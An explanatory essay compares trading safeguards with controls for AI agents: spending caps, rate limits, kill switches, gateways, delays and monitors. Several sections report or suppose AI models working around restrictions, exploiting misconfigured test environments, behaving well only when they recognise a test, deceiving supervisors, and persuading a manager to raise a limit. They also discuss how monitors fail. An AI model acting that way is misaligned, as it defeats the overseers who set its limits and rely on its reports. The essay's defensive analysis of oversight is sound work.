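Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, began a 2024 article in *The Atlantic* with the Flash Crash. He worried about agents that keep running after the people who started them have lost interest. He wanted a standard way for agents to wind down after a certain time, number of actions or amount of impact, and labels on internet traffic showing when it came from an agent. He regards agency as a matter of degree and compares it to "dials" that go from 0 to 11 (Berkman Klein Center, 2024). Participants in a later workshop at the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, discussed "license plates"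 for agents, which would work like the identifier that links each share order to a broker.

In May 2026, Phil Venables, a former head of information security at Goldman Sachs, mapped trading controls onto AI agents. *Useful Is Not Governable*, a post by the blogger meelod, argues that the lesson from finance is to have operational controls ready before a failure, rather than that AI needs a literal circuit breaker. Knight Capital's failure supports this view. A market-wide halt would not have fixed Knight's faulty router, but an exposure limit could have stopped it within seconds or minutes.

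Others want circuit breakers because they fear that many agents could fail together. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* describes a possible cascade among millions of agents, each working as intended. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses the Flash Crash as a case study and warns that groups of learning programs can behave chaotically, with tiny initial differences leading to very different results. In some models, chaotic behaviour becomes typical as the number of agents grows. The paper reports that no such behaviour was known in the leading AI systems of early 2025.

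*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes safeguards for AI agents that deal with one another inside a controlled economy. Automatic monitors would look for warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking over a resource, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly. The first response would be local, such as higher transaction costs or a limit on how many requests an agent can send. In a severe case, the system would pause all non-essential activity and resume full operation only after the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

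US share halts end after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has understood the problem. Requiring a diagnosis before agents restart would keep them from repeating the same mistake. However, a pause with no fixed end is more disruptive, and agents that could foresee it would have a stronger reason to finish what they were doing before it began, as in the magnet effect. Raising costs gradually should reduce that incentive because there is no single threshold to act before.

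### An agent that buys office supplies

Suppose a small company lets an AI agent buy its office supplies. Its payment provider applies five controls.

| Control | Setting | Nearest equivalent in trading |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per payment | $200 | Limit on the size of an order |
| Running total | $1,000 a day | Exposure limit |
| Rate limit | 5 payments an hour | Limit on repeated orders |
| Stop | The office manager can cancel the card and any waiting payments | Kill switch |
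| Log | Time, seller, amount and the agent's stated reason | Audit trail |

Different faults get different distances through these controls.

| What goes wrong | What happens | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders 500 boxes of paper instead of 5, for $12,500 | The cap blocks the payment | $0 |
| A fault makes it reorder a $45 printer cartridge every minute | The rate limit slows it, and the running total blocks the 23rd payment of the day | $990 a day |
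| A fake shop sells it a $180 chair | The payment passes every check | $180 |
| It pays for a $600 monitor in three parts of $200 | Each part passes, although the manager wanted to approve anything over $200 | $600 |

The cartridge fault shows why the company needs both a running total and a rate limit. With only the total, the agent would use up its daily allowance in 22 minutes. Adding the rate limit would make the allowance last about four hours, and the manager might look at the log in that time. If the fault began at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looked until 8 a.m. on Monday, the agent would spend four daily allowances, or $3,960, because the total resets at midnight. With neither control, it would spend $167,400.

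The provider has to count payments when the agent requests them, as brokers must count orders that have not yet traded. Otherwise, an agent that makes 20 simultaneous requests for $180 each could spend $3,600, because each request would be checked before any of the others had been counted. The limits should also cover the company's whole account, because three agents with separate limits of $1,000 can together spend $3,000, much as a faulty trading program can use up a separate limit on each exchange.

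Some costs have no close equivalent in share trading. A $15 monthly subscription adds only $15 to today's total but commits the company to $180 over a year, so the provider should count the full $180. Stopping the agent can also cost money. If the manager stops it after it has ordered desk tops from one supplier but before it has ordered the legs from another, the company is left with tops and no legs, much as a trading firm stopped between two offsetting trades is left with an unhedged position.

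Similar controls already exist for agents that handle customers' money. According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, the online broker Robinhood lets customers limit the capital and assets an agent can use, see what it does and disconnect it quickly. At least 50,000 of Robinhood's 14 million or so active users showed interest in the first month. These safeguards can limit a customer's losses, but a permitted trade or purchase can still be a bad one.

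### Choosing a warning sign

The price is a stock market's one obvious warning sign. It is public and changes within microseconds, and a large fall is usually either harmful in itself or evidence of something important. An AI agent that edits files or answers customers produces no comparable number.

The warning signs in *Distributional AGI Safety* are possible substitutes, but nobody has a long record of what is normal for them. US exchanges had decades of price data when they set their first thresholds, yet those thresholds triggered a halt in 1997 that the exchanges later called needless. A designer who has to guess how quickly healthy agents create new tools is likely to set worse thresholds.

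Controls could also look for signs of trouble in individual agents. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) reports that the bank has a research system that "reads the mind" of agents built on large language models and flags when they are about to do something risky. Such a warning would come before the action, whereas a price moves only after trades have begun.

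Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take nearly 34 hours of staff time a day. The reviewers would soon have good reason to dismiss warnings without reading them, as the trader at Citigroup did. The company could instead let the monitor block actions automatically, but the monitor would then block about 1,000 legitimate actions a day.

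Many useful controls in finance do not depend on price movements. A limit on Knight's total exposure would have worked even if share prices had barely changed. A company can limit how much an agent spends, how many files it deletes and how many messages it sends without any general measure of danger. The lack of a price is therefore a serious problem for a circuit breaker that covers many agents, but a small one for limits on a single agent.

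Frazier reports that Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, has proposed that large financial institutions send regulators encrypted information about their activities. Regulators could analyse the combined data for signs of trouble without learning which institution was doing what. Companies could share data about their AI agents in the same way, which might reveal that thousands of agents were about to act on the same false information. The companies would first need to agree on what to report.

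### Putting a gateway in the way

Every US share order passes through a broker's checks and then a venue's computers, and an ordinary investor controls neither. An agent with a web browser, an email account and permission to run software has many ways to act. The office-supplies agent could stay within its card limits and still agree by email to pay a $5,000 invoice.

A company can create its own gateway by withholding passwords and card details from the agent and making it submit each request to a separate program. AI developers already do something similar in testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories, which checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This combines a hard block, a kill switch and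 an alert, and the block takes effect without waiting for the person to respond.

Anthropic's classifier differs from a pre-trade limit in two important ways. It has to judge what an action means, so it will sometimes be wrong, whereas a payment provider can add up dollars exactly. Anthropic also runs both the model and the classifier, which is the kind of self-policing the SEC's Market Access Rule was meant to prevent. An outside payment provider is more independent, but it can check only payments.

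A gateway also has to be set up properly. When Anthropic searched records of its recent evaluations, it found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, though none of this compromised outside systems. Knight and Citigroup similarly had controls that did not cover the route that mattered.

Gateways are hardest to impose on people who do not want them, because they can run an agent on their own computer and remove its safeguards. The websites and services the agent uses could still apply limits, and Zittrain's labels would help them recognise it, but an agent blocked by one service may try another. Share orders moved between exchanges in the same way in 2010. US markets dealt with that problem through common price bands, but no authority has the power to impose common limits across the whole internet.

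### When nobody can undo the harm

Exchanges can undo some trades. After the Flash Crash, they cancelled trades that included purchases of Apple shares at nearly $100,000 each, according to the AI Incident Database. But Unmitigated Risk's *AI Agent Security* concludes from Knight Capital that there is "no undo button" when an automated system makes a catastrophic decision.

Knight's experience is more typical, since exchanges cancel only clearly erroneous trades. But the direct harm from a bad trade is nearly always a loss of money, which someone with enough capital can repay. A customer can often get money back for a bad purchase too. Money helps much less if an agent publishes patients' medical records or deletes the only copy of a research project.

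A company can prepare for this by sorting actions by whether they can be reversed before the agent starts work. It might let the agent place refundable orders freely, require a person to approve non-refundable ones, and send deleted files to a folder that keeps them for 30 days. The folder makes deletion reversible with little effort. Publishing information can't be made reversible this way, so the company needs to check the information before the agent publishes it.

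Turning an agent off can also be unsafe. The University of York distinguishes systems that become safe when turned off from those that must keep running to remain safe. The office-supplies agent belongs to the first group. An agent that controls a laboratory's ventilation belongs to the second, so its kill switch should hand control to a simple backup system.

### Speed and strategic ability

The main objection to borrowing controls from finance is that trading programs are narrow. Power Peg sent orders extremely fast, but it had no model of Knight's staff or the firm's limits and could not have looked for a way around them, whereas a capable AI agent might look for one.

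An agent may outmatch its supervisor in speed or in strategic ability. One way to tell which is to imagine pausing the agent just before it acts and giving a competent supervisor a week to study the action. The problem is speed if the supervisor would then make the right decision, but if they would still approve something harmful because the agent's plan was too subtle or deceptive, the problem is strategic ability, which more time would not solve.

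Knight clearly had a problem of speed and Citigroup one of attention, since anyone who had looked properly at a $444 billion basket would have cancelled it. The Flash Crash is less clear, because experts still disagreed about its causes after investigators had spent months studying the data. But the difficulty came from the number of programs and their interactions. There is no evidence that the fund's program or the high-frequency traders' programs were planning to defeat the market's safeguards.

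Markets do provide some evidence about strategic behavior, because the people who use trading programs plan around rules. Investors may sell early when they expect a halt, Sarao spoofed for years before prosecutors charged him, and Citigroup's traders raised their own limits without permission. This is not very encouraging, since it shows that people of ordinary ability can evade controls for years.

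Once investigators had Sarao's orders and knew how his program worked, they could understand what he had done. The history of algorithmic trading includes no case in which experts had complete records and still could not understand a program's plans. We can therefore learn a good deal from this history about supervising fast programs, a little about supervising strategists as capable as ourselves, and almost nothing about supervising much more capable ones.

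*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) argues that autonomous agents could probably exploit unstable conditions more flexibly than the algorithms of 2010 could, and might even cause instability deliberately. This prediction is not an experimental result, but it is plausible for agents that can read the rules and reason about how others will respond. Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes external limits on what a machine can do as temporary and auxiliary at best, and argues that lasting safety depends on what the machine is trying to achieve.

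Hard limits have an advantage over safeguards that depend on understanding an agent's intentions. If the 23rd cartridge order exceeds the limit, the payment provider refuses it whether it comes from a software fault or a clever plan. Greater intelligence does not let an agent spend more, provided it cannot change the limit or reach money by another route.

But a limit on spending is only an indirect limit on harm. If *L* is the most an agent can spend and *h* is the greatest harm it can do per dollar, then

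harm ≤ h × L

For an agent that wastes money by accident, *h* is usually no more than about 1. An agent that chooses payments for their effects could do much more damage. If it spent $50 on adverts with false claims about a rival, and the company had to pay $500,000 in damages, *h* would be 10,000. Reducing the daily limit from $1,000 to $100 would not prevent that purchase. An agent could also persuade the manager to raise the limit, which is one reason to give that decision to someone who does not work with the agent every day.

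### Evidence on whether agents respect limits

By late 2026, AI developers and government testers had provided some direct evidence. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that the company's model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and everyday internal use, and had sometimes worked around restrictions. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

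The report does not show how common such behaviour is, because a list of incidents leaves out the occasions when the model stopped as it should have. It also does not establish that Claude was trying to deceive its supervisors. An agent may work around a restriction because it treats it as an obstacle to finishing its task. Power Peg could not do this, and because an agent can, a company cannot assume it will stop when it meets a limit. Cutting off web access was a sensible response because it removed the route instead of relying on the model to behave differently.

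Monitoring is also becoming harder. Developers commonly use a second language model to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both, and to block harmful actions before they happen. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used pre-release tests of leading models to track the properties that make this monitoring possible. They found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. Their employer, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring methods are still poorly understood.

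This matters most for the strategic gap. Investigators could use the design of Sarao's program as evidence of his intent. An agent's reasoning text can serve a similar purpose, but if it becomes less informative, the log will show what the agent did and give few clues about why. A spending limit is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasons. Companies may therefore have to rely more on limits while agents become better at causing harm within them.

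Under the University of York's guidance, people who lack the "time, knowledge or skill" to override a system can still exercise control by deciding whether to let it operate at all. This works well for a fast but simple program, which will probably behave in use as it did in a realistic test. It is less reliable for an agent that can recognise a test, because the agent may behave well only during the test.

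### Slowing the agents down

Instead of building controls that work at machine speed, regulators could try to slow the machines. Stock markets have two well-known designs for this.

The US exchange IEX delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second), partly by sending it through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre. IEX receives prices from other exchanges without this delay. Suppose an investor has an order on IEX to buy at the midpoint between the market's best buying and selling prices, which is $10.01. Prices on other exchanges then fall, lowering the midpoint to $9.99. A fast trader who notices first will try to sell to the investor at $10.01. While that trader's order is in the coil, IEX lowers the investor's price to $9.99, which saves the investor two cents a share.

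*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed a bigger change, replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions held perhaps every tenth of a second. Each auction would treat all the orders since the previous one as simultaneous and set a single price. The paper argued that continuous trading makes firms spend heavily on tiny improvements in speed, because the first order to arrive wins however small its lead. It estimated that price gaps between the E-mini and SPY alone were worth about $75 million a year to the fastest firms.

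If a market held an auction every tenth of a second, a firm with a lead of 10 microseconds, about the length of a typical race in London shares, would benefit only when news arrived in time for it to reach the next auction but too late for its slower rival. If news is equally likely at any moment, this would happen once in 10,000 times. The rest of the time, both firms would reach the same auction and have to compete on price.

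IEX's delay and regularly spaced auctions both reduce the reward for being slightly faster than another machine, but neither slows trading enough for a person to keep up. A simple human reaction takes about 600 times as long as the delay and more than twice as long as the interval between auctions. Each stock would have 234,000 auctions in a normal trading day, and a faulty program could take part in all of them.

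Pete Kyle, one of the researchers who studied the Flash Crash, has proposed a way of trading that is closer to human speed. As Frazier describes it, traders would state how many shares they want and the maximum rate at which they are willing to trade, and the market would fill the order gradually. The fund that sold 75,000 contracts in 2010 averaged about 3,750 a minute. If it had spread the sale evenly over a trading day of six and a half hours, it would have sold about 190 a minute, and people would have had hours to notice and respond. But traders could still choose a high rate, so the market would need to set its own limit to guarantee people that time.

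Longer delays are often practical outside markets. For example, it rarely matters whether an office's printer paper arrives at 10:00 or 11:00. A person still could not review everything, since an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would need nearly 17 hours of review at 30 seconds per action. If the company delayed only the 20 most expensive or least reversible actions, reviewing them would take ten minutes. The agent should wait for approval rather than proceed if nobody replies within an hour, because the reviewer may not have seen the request.

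Companies will want to shorten these delays where speed is an advantage, such as in buying scarce tickets or responding to a cyberattack. Regulators may then need to set a minimum delay for all of them, as IEX does for everyone who trades there. A delay helps only if the supervisor can recognise a harmful action given time. If the agent is deceptive enough, the supervisor might study a payment for the full hour and still approve it.
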